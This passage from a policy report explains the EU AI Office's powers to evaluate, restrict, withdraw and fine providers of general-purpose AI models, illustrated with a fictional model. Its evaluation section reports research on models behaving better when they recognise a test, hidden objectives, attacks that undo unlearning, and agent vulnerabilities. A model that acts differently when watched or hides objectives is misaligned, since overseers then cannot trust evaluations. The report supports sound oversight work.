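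The decision can also set a minimum speed, which matters more than it may seem. Suppose testers want an agent to attempt 1,000 hacking tasks, and each attempt takes 200 requests to the model:

1,000 × 200 = 200,000 requests

A test of 200,000 requests would take almost three days at 50 requests per minute but only 40 minutes at 5,000 per minute, so at the higher rate the testers could correct a mistake and rerun the test the same afternoon. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. An automatic system that locks any account used to ask hundreds of questions about nerve agents would be such a constraint.

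The regulation doesn't limit the Commission to the access that the provider's own employees have, but its requests must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. For example, officials checking whether Tern's public chatbot gives bad medical advice would struggle to explain why they need its weights.

A more unusual provision lets the Commission have logging of its own tests switched off, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the test questions might train its next version to pass them, or work out what officials suspect. But companies also use logs to detect theft. If Orrin stopped recording who opened the weights while outside experts were working on them, it might be impossible to establish later who had copied them. A sensible compromise would be to stop recording questions and answers but keep measuring how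 much data leaves Orrin's servers. The Commission would need to keep its own record of the tests so that Orrin could check any result it disputed.

### What deeper access adds

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Testers with black-box access can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The Commission can demand all three levels, which the table divides further.

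| Access | What testers can establish with it that they couldn't with the access above |
|---|---|
| The public product | How the model responds to customers, with its filters on |
| An API without filters or trained refusals | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or merely declines to use it |
| The probabilities of possible answers | How likely a rare answer is, without waiting for it to appear |
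| Internal state, which testers can read and change | Whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test |
| Weights, which testers can retrain | Whether an ability that the developer removed comes back easily |
| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Whether customers get the same model that the testers examined, and how well the company protects it |

The value of seeing probabilities is easy to calculate. Suppose Tern begins a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the text would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. But a language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. If the first three tokens of the dangerous answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, each given the tokens before it, then the chance that Tern starts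 this way is:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The tester gets the figure of one in 10,000 from a single calculation. The method works only for wordings the tester thinks of, and a model can give the same instructions in many ways.

Experiments on whether deeper access helps testers have had mixed results. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the objective, while the team that could only query the model didn't. One unsuccessful team is very little evidence, and the other three may have succeeded because of the training data, not the weights. In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped,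 but the agent did best with tools that only queried them.

Both experiments used behaviours that the researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary a lot with how researchers plant a behaviour, and that it's unclear whether the same tools would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

The evidence for retraining is better. In 2025 Che and colleagues took models that had undergone "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, and attacked them in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six altering the model's internal state or weights. Retraining undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, a tiny amount. The success rate of the six attacks also gave a conservative estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work, so testers with the weights can learn something about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

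Testers who can change a model's internal state can find bad behaviour that they would miss by only asking it questions. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse.

A regulator doesn't need deep access to every model. If testers get working attack code through an ordinary API, they have proved that the model can write it, and access to the weights would add little. Deeper access is most useful when simpler tests find nothing and officials need to know whether to believe the result.

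Testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they count more than 20 working days as the long end of current practice. Testers carrying out an evaluation under Article 92 usually won't have to finish before a launch, because the model will already be on sale.

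### How the EU got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, to a limited group of organisations. The AI Office held talks with the company but didn't get access. In early May Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

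OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model for finding software flaws. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer in May. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, said of Mythos that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, access".

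Anthropic promised ENISA access in June, around the time it released the successor model, Mythos 5, to selected partners. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). For 18 days in June, US export controls would have made it illegal to supply the model to a foreign agency without a licence, but that explains only a small part of the delay.

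Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" when he announced the access on 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The prospect of a compulsory request may have helped persuade Anthropic, though the company had promised access before the Commission could issue one.

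ENISA helps to defend European networks but doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its access to Mythos 5 doesn't replace an evaluation by the AI Office. ENISA can look for weak points that an attacker might find with the model, but it can't fine Anthropic or order it to hand over the weights. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency had no access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, for the time being. Anthropic could withhold access because the arrangement was voluntary.

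The Commission might have had more control under Article 92. It could argue that a single decision covers both 5 and 5.1 if they came from the same large training run. But it would first have to show that the Act applied to a model that only approved partners could use. That probably depends on whether Anthropic supplied the model to any partner in the EU.

### Testing by agreement in the UK and the US

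The British and American institutes have been testing models by agreement since before the AI Office had any power to demand access. In August 2024 the US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The British government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025.

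Such arrangements can give testers deep access and lead to quick repairs when a company wants to cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI gave British testers prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with versions of its models that had some protections switched off. American testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with another attack could have taken over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report.

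The two institutes have different kinds of leverage. The American one belongs to the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw two models with a single letter in June 2026. A company that refuses it access has to consider what the rest of the department might do. The British institute can offer skilled testers and a respected opinion, but the British government has no comparable power over an American developer's model. The executive order of June 2026 may widen this difference, since its voluntary framework offers the US government up to 30 days of early access.

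Both institutes often see a model before its release, when the company can still fix faults before anyone exploits them, whereas the AI Office's formal power is most clearly available after release. But when testing is voluntary, the company decides what testers see and for how long, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to agree. Article 92 is therefore likely to matter most for the few providers that refuse access or offer too little, while cooperative companies continue to deal with testers informally.

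### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen reported by Pisonero Hernández. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people for the Office, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

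Pour Demain, a non-profit with an office in Brussels, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, Christoph reports. That number isn't comparable with the 140 people in the whole Office, because many of them do other work. Even if all 38 newcomers had joined the safety unit, it would have had only about 80 people, half the recommended number. Not all of them could test models, because some would have to read the answers to information requests and prepare legal cases. Where the same company provides the model and the product, the Office also has to enforce other rules, including bans on certain manipulative systems and the labelling of AI-generated content.

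The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the post of lead scientific adviser, who would help to evaluate models, was still unfilled months after applications closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

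Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, or hire them through ordinary EU procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should be quickest in an emergency.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban on them would exclude many of the best candidates, since evaluators mostly learn how to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally"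 that the expert fails the criteria. This makes it hard for a company to delay a test by challenging the testers.

There may be few experts to choose from. When the AI Office held a workshop on external evaluators in July 2026, it selected 20 organisations with relevant experience, and 19 took part. That isn't a count of the whole field, but Christoph also describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as thin. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office wants to score the qualifications and independence of evaluators that companies engage to meet their own duties. The Commission would probably have to recruit from the same organisations for its own tests, so it and the companies could both be relying on a few busy groups.

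The civil-society open letter that Uuk summarises also asks the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations. With its current staff, the Office could probably do a few in-depth evaluations a year if it chose the models carefully, but it could not test every new version of every model with systemic risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop on the idea for January 2027.

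An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a tester with a fixed list of questions would miss. If engineers mentioned that a new training method had made the model better at hiding its mistakes, the evaluator could investigate that week, whereas the Commission would have to know enough to request the right information. The AI Office suggests that access might include models used only inside the company, incident records, and advance notice of new training methods. The Office's formal power over unreleased models is in dispute, so evaluators could gain access with a company's consent where a compulsory order might fail in court.

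Relying on a company's consent for access can compromise the evaluators' independence. The company might insist on approving their report, and evaluators who spend months with its staff may come to share their view of the risks. The AI Office has asked experts when a company may delay or redact a publication, whether the evaluators should indicate where it has done so, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. None of this is a binding plan yet, and the Office hasn't decided who would grade the evaluators or settle disputes about access.

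### The risk of a leak

A model's weights are easy to steal once someone has access to them. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A thief could run the model without filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer could also lose the product of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Testers can leak valuable information without taking the weights. Reports of successful jailbreaks would be useful to criminals, and an evaluator who works for several developers might carry one company's methods to another. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reveal trade secrets. In 2024 researchers used such probabilities to work out part of the internal structure of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

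The implementing regulation requires experts to commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess those protocols before appointing an expert. Article 78 of the AI Act also limits authorities to the data they strictly need and requires them to delete it afterwards. But the implementing regulation doesn't specify a security standard, so a company can't tell in advance whether an expert's systems will be as secure as its own.

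Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably control these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure rooms and records of who opened which file. They also recommend "structured access", in which testers use an API to examine or alter the model's internal state without handling the weights. They base their argument mostly on a review of existing practice, not on tests of these safeguards against a capable spy. Some more ambitious alternatives, such as cryptographic proofs that a company ran a test correctly, are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

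The risk of a leak is a strong argument against sending copies of weights to Brussels, but a weaker one against deep access, because the Commission can ask for access to weights without taking a copy. Inspectors could retrain Tern on Orrin's own computers, with no way to send files out, and leave with only their test results and notes. Letting them near the weights would still add some risk, but so does every employee with access, and a company that objected would have to explain why a few supervised inspectors were more dangerous than its own staff.

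## Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk or take a general-purpose model off the EU market. It has not announced any such order. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

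How well an order works depends mostly on where the model runs. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

### The measures in Article 93

The text in the European Commission's online edition allows these measures only where they are "necessary and appropriate", and sets extra conditions for two of them. The table applies these rules to Tern, the fictional model from Orrin Labs.

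| Measure | Extra condition | What it could mean for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance order | It must concern the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | Orrin publishes a missing summary of its training content |
| Risk reduction | An official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Orrin blocks requests for working attack code |
| Restriction | None | Orrin supplies Tern only to security firms it has vetted |
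| Withdrawal | None | Orrin stops supplying Tern in the EU |
| Recall | None | Customers with their own copies stop using them |

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their meaning for a model is not entirely clear. If customers use the model through an API, the two have almost the same effect, because customers can no longer use the model once the provider stops supplying it.

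Compliance orders don't cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If Orrin protected Tern's weights badly, the Commission could fine Orrin for the breach. But to make Orrin improve its security, the Commission would apparently have to either evaluate Tern and find serious cause for concern before ordering the change, or restrict sales until Orrin made it. This gap may be an oversight. A recital that Springlex reproduces describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general, which supports a broader reading of the power.

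The three strongest measures have the fewest written conditions. On a plain reading, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous enough model even if its provider had broken no rule, but it would have to show that a milder measure wouldn't work.

### Binding commitments

If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding instead of ordering a measure. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can settle a case by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

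Orrin might promise that Tern will refuse at least 99 percent of a fixed set of requests for attack code, and that an outside laboratory will check this every three months. Such a promise is useful because the Commission can tell whether Orrin has kept it. A promise to "strengthen safeguards" would be almost impossible to enforce.

Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can reopen proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment, because Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure the Commission "requested", and providers offer commitments voluntarily.

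### Interim measures

A full investigation can take years, so Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

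This is a low standard of proof, but it still requires a breach. If Orrin had tested Tern thoroughly and taken every precaution the Act requires, the Commission couldn't use interim measures merely because Tern was dangerous, and would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

The regulation provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings" but doesn't mention them once proceedings are open. Read literally, this would require the Commission to decide on any interim measures against OpenAI and Anthropic before opening the proceedings it is preparing. The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures.

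Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. If Orrin kept selling Tern despite such an order, the Commission could fine Orrin for the original breach once it had proved that breach, but perhaps not for disobeying the order. Orrin could also argue in court that the Commission had no authority to create interim measures through an implementing regulation, since the Act's own articles on general-purpose models don't mention such measures.

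A recent competition case gives some idea of how the Commission uses similar powers. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp within five days (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years while the investigation continues. An interim ban on an AI model could therefore last longer than the model's commercial life.

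### Fines

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, ignore a measure requested under Article 93, refuse access to a model, or fail to answer a request for information correctly and completely.

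For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

3% × €10 billion = €300 million

Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Judging by a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the figures probably come from Article 99(5), which punishes companies for giving misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems. A lower maximum would reward concealment. If the company in the example could be fined only €100 million for withholding documents, it might withhold them to avoid a €300 million fine for what they proved.

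The €15 million maximum applies to companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, that is three-quarters of its annual turnover. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so it would rarely have reason to impose the maximum. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those under the code of practice.

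For a large company, losing the European market could cost more than the fine. If the company with €10 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, its sales there would be about €5.5 million a day and would equal a €300 million fine after about 55 days. A company that expected a slow investigation might be tempted to ignore a withdrawal order and keep selling. Daily penalties would remove much of that temptation, but Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" only in passing, without setting a rate or expressly allowing the Commission to impose them.

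The Commission can be slow to issue fines. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. For general-purpose AI models, it has five years from the end of a breach to fine the provider. Each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### Switching off a hosted model

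The US order of June 2026 is the best example of a sudden withdrawal. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the order, Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide by midnight. The institute says hundreds of millions of people use such services.

Security teams complained most loudly, because they use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the order's reversal. They argued that it deprived defenders of a tool while a Chinese company, Zhipu, filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter that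 also stressed the need to repair vulnerable networks. A researcher quoted by the R Street Institute said the government had "scored an own goal" if its aim was defence.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5. That loss seems to have come from the government's separate supply-chain dispute with Anthropic, so the export order may not have caused it.

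These letters show what experts feared, but nobody appears to have measured how many flaws went unrepaired. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had built into their software a year earlier would do more damage.

Two studies measured the effects of an earlier shutdown in Italy. In March 2023 the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around internet blocks. A later study of about 36,000 programmers had mixed results, and less experienced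 programmers briefly did better without ChatGPT.

An EU order would be easier to follow than the American one because it would depend on where customers are, not on their nationality. A provider can block European internet and billing addresses without switching the model off for everyone. Some users would get round the block by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. The provider would also have to make sure that cloud companies reselling the model cut off their European customers.

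The Commission can limit the damage by restricting a model instead of withdrawing it fully. It could let hospitals and known security teams keep the model, much as US officials did when they partly lifted their controls on 26 June. It could also give customers a month to switch if the danger is not immediate. Cornelißen advises project managers to prepare by treating the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and rehearsing a move to a second provider or a model they host themselves.

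### Open-weight models

If Orrin had published Tern's weights, a recall would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. If 100,000 people had the weights and 99.9 percent deleted them when asked, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could put the weights back online.

An order would still reduce casual misuse and accidents. Orrin would have to delete its official downloads, close any paid service running Tern in the EU and stop releasing improved versions there. Most European businesses would probably stop using the model too, since they would struggle to justify a recalled product to customers and insurers. But the order would hardly affect a criminal group that already had a copy. If the danger was hacking, a recall could even help attackers, because law-abiding security teams would give up the model while attackers kept using it.

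The Commission would also have trouble getting copies removed from other websites. Article 93 applies to providers, and under the Commission's guidelines the provider is the developer that uploads a model, not the website that hosts it. Orrin can remove its own upload but not the hundreds of altered copies that others may have posted. The websites hosting those copies might remove them voluntarily, or under the Digital Services Act if they count as illegal content.

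The best time to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Interim measures could block the release if the provider had already broken a rule, for example by failing to notify the Commission that the model would cross the compute threshold. That duty can arise before training ends. But Euronews has reported doubts about whether the Act covers models still in testing, and a provider facing interim measures would raise the same objection.

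### Providers outside the EU

A non-EU provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Under *Article 54*, the AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider on any compliance question.

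The representative is useful for delivering letters and obtaining documents, but much less useful in a serious dispute. A representative with reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and inform the AI Office immediately. The Commission would learn of the problem but lose its contact in the EU. It also can't fine the representative in the provider's place, because Article 101 applies only to providers.

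Collecting a fine is difficult if the company has no assets in the EU. The EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable through national courts, which can seize a bank account in Dublin or money that a German customer owes the company. Courts outside the EU don't have to help, and American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. Since 2022, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without an EU office, more than €90 million in total. The campaign group noyb complained in 2025 that the company had ignored them. For general-purpose models, the Commission has five years to enforce a fine after it becomes final, and each attempt to collect it restarts that period.

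The Commission might instead try to block access to a general-purpose model, but the AI Act gives it no express power to make internet or app-store companies do so. Product-safety law lets national authorities have websites blocked as a last resort when a product poses a serious risk. This power could apply to a chatbot, which is an AI system, but not easily to a file of weights.

The Commission can more easily enforce its orders against European companies that use the model. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a European company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can then order that company to withdraw the model and can collect a fine from it. This closes a loophole, but it could make a small software company responsible for a model it didn't train and may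 not fully understand.

This probably matters little for the largest American developers, which have offices and paying customers in Europe. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in the EU has much less to lose by ignoring an order.

### Updated and fine-tuned versions

A designation still applies after the provider updates its model, because the Commission counts every version from the same large training run as one model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this is true regardless of how much computation the provider adds. The one-third compute test applies when other companies change the model.

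Suppose that the Commission has designated Tern, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is 2 × 10^24.

| Change to Tern | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Orrin fine-tunes it and releases Tern 1.1 | Same model, so the designation continues |
| Orrin starts again with a new large training run | New model, which needs its own classification |
| A customer fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP | The customer normally doesn't become a provider |
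| A customer trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | New model; the customer becomes its provider, and the Commission presumes that it has systemic risk |

The last result changes if the customer doesn't know how much compute Orrin used and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the customer then compares its own compute with a third of the general threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Its 2.5 × 10^24 falls below that, so it doesn't become a provider, although it would if it knew or could estimate Orrin's figure.

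The guidelines don't specify whether an order under Article 93 also covers later versions of a model. If the Commission ordered Orrin to withdraw "Tern", the Commission's broad definition of a model would extend the order to Tern 1.1, even if Orrin had released that version to fix the fault. If the order named only "Tern 1.0", Orrin could change the version number and keep supplying the model. A better order would define the fault and how Orrin could prove it was fixed. For example, it could ban every version from the same training run until independent testers could no longer get that version to produce working attack code.

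Such an order would also cover versions that customers had fine-tuned on Orrin's servers, because Orrin could switch them off. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so Orrin might count as having made those changes.

Downloaded weights are harder to deal with. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little computation, far less than a third of the original amount, so the compute test suggests that they aren't a provider. But the change may greatly increase the systemic risk, which is one of the things the test is supposed to indicate. The Commission calls the test only "indicative" and could treat such a case as an exception. Otherwise, the only provider it could order to withdraw the altered version would be Orrin, which doesn't control it.

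## Legal limits on these powers

A provider that objects to a designation, a demand for information or an order to withdraw a model can go to court. No EU court appears to have ruled yet on the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so lawyers have to reason from earlier cases about cement makers, Facebook and an online fashion retailer. In the United States, two courts reached opposite results in August and September 2026 on the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

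### How much the Commission can ask for

EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate. A measure has to serve its aim, go no further than the aim requires, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. Article 78 of the AI Act is stricter about data and limits requests to what is "strictly necessary". The Commission also has to give reasons, because a company can't argue that a question is unnecessary without knowing its purpose.

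The leading case on the reasons a regulator must give for demanding information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). In 2011 the European Commission, which suspected a cartel, ordered cement companies to answer a very long questionnaire. The Court annulled the order because it found the Commission's reasons "excessively succinct, vague and generic". Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation* explains that neither the companies nor the judges could tell from those reasons whether the Commission needed the information. The Court expected more precision partly because the investigation had been running for over two years.

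Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016) reads the ruling as requiring a fuller explanation for a more burdensome request. The judges didn't find that the questionnaire itself was too long. A first letter asking how the fictional Orrin Labs protects the weights of its model, Tern, would need only a short explanation. If the Commission demanded all of Tern's training data a year into an investigation, it would have to describe the breach it suspected and explain why a sample wouldn't do. But winning on this ground might only delay the request, since the Commission could send it again with better reasons.

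Courts can uphold a broad request if the Commission explains it well. In May 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook to hand over internal documents that matched a list of search terms. The terms included "big question", "for free" and "not good for us", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Facebook complained that such ordinary phrases caught irrelevant and private material, including employees' correspondence about medical and autopsy reports.

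The EU's General Court, which hears most companies' challenges first, dismissed the case three years later. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), Facebook hadn't shown that the request went beyond what was necessary. It had to show what was wrong with particular search terms, because a general complaint about the volume of documents wasn't enough. Its parent company, Meta, appealed, so the ruling may not be final.

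Facebook won some protection for private material. In *Order of the President of the General Court* (2020), the president of the EU General Court suspended the request for sensitive personal documents unrelated to the business until the Commission set up a "virtual data room". A few officials could then read those documents alongside the company's lawyers and put only the relevant ones on file.

On this reasoning, the Commission could probably demand every internal Orrin email that mentions the word "jailbreak". A demand for user conversations would be harder to justify. The search terms in the Facebook case were aimed at the company's own business records and caught private matters by accident, whereas a chatbot's logs consist largely of other people's private matters. The Commission would need a safeguard like the data room for most of what it read.

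### Questions a provider doesn't have to answer

A company in an EU investigation has a limited right not to incriminate itself. In *Orkem*, a 1989 case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they prove a breach. The Commission can't compel an answer that amounts to admitting the breach, because it has to prove the breach itself.

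The Commission could therefore ask Orrin which tests it ran on Tern before release and what the results were, but it couldn't make Orrin explain why it had failed to assess the risks properly. *Orkem* doesn't protect logs and training data, since they exist whether or not anyone asks for them.

Some questions fall between these two. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which is a question of fact. If it asked how many "serious incidents" a company had left unreported, the company would have to classify its own conduct under the Act, and the answer could be an admission. The Commission can avoid this by asking for a description of every event and classifying the events itself.

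Developers may also have to give EU regulators their internal legal advice. EU courts don't protect correspondence with a company's in-house lawyers in competition investigations, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* in 2010, and they might take the same view under the AI Act. American courts generally do protect it. If Orrin's own lawyer called a test reckless in an email, Orrin might be able to withhold that email from American regulators but not from EU ones.

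### Replies, files and secrets

Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the provider gets at least 21 days, which the Commission can extend if the provider gives good reasons. The reply can have up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, about 40,000 words in total, plus annexes of evidence. That is enough room for a legal argument, but three weeks is short for a technical one because a provider that disputes an official test may need to rebuild and rerun it.

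Before ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. Article 94 of the AI Act applies this procedural right from EU product-safety law. In urgent cases, the authority can issue the order before the company responds.

The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted. A few named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can normally see the whole unredacted file, provided they don't pass anything on. If Hugging Face had supplied records for a case about OpenAI's hack, OpenAI's outside experts could examine them in full, but its own engineers would see a redacted version. This protects Hugging Face, but it means the people who best understand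 OpenAI's model couldn't check all the evidence.

The right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so a provider may never learn how the panel's members debated an alert. The Commission can still disclose such documents if it needs them to prove a breach.

Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. It controls what they may reveal and how they store it, but doesn't entitle a company to refuse a request because the answer is secret. The company may have to identify its secrets document by document and supply a non-confidential version. If it misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Nobody could identify the secrets in millions of conversations by hand, so both the company and the Commission have a reason to keep a request for logs small.

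### Challenging a designation in the EU

The most useful precedent on designation is *Zalando v Commission*, a case about the Digital Services Act. In April 2023 the Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando as a very large platform, based on a figure of 83 million monthly users. Zalando objected that the law covers only the part of its site where other companies sell. By its estimate, that part reached about 30 million people, below the 45 million threshold.

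The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. Zalando couldn't separate the users who had seen other sellers' products from those who had seen only its own, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. The company said it would appeal.

Developers face a similar problem with training compute, because failed experiments don't count towards the threshold. If Orrin had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total and claimed that a quarter of it went on failed experiments, the remaining 9 × 10^24 would put the model below the threshold of 10^25. But if Orrin's records didn't show which runs were which, a court following *Zalando* might well let the Commission use the full 1.2 × 10^25.

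An individual designation under Annex XIII involves more judgement, and EU judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission. They look for factual errors, missing reasons, an unfair procedure or a manifestly wrong assessment. Orrin would therefore be more likely to win by showing that officials had tested an outdated version of Tern than by arguing that Tern's hacking skills were unremarkable.

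Judges can also annul a measure because the Commission used the wrong kind of legislation, even if its aim is lawful. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission should have set out the method for calculating them in a delegated act. A provider could use that ruling to challenge the interim measures created by the July 2026 regulation, which is an implementing act, although the two cases aren't identical.

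A company normally has two months to challenge a binding decision. EU courts could treat the "simple requests" of August 2026 as invitations, in which case a company would have to wait for a binding decision before suing. The decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. Zalando waited more than two years for its judgment and Facebook almost three. A model may be obsolete by then, so for many providers the request to suspend a decision will matter more than the final ruling.

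### American limits on searches and subpoenas

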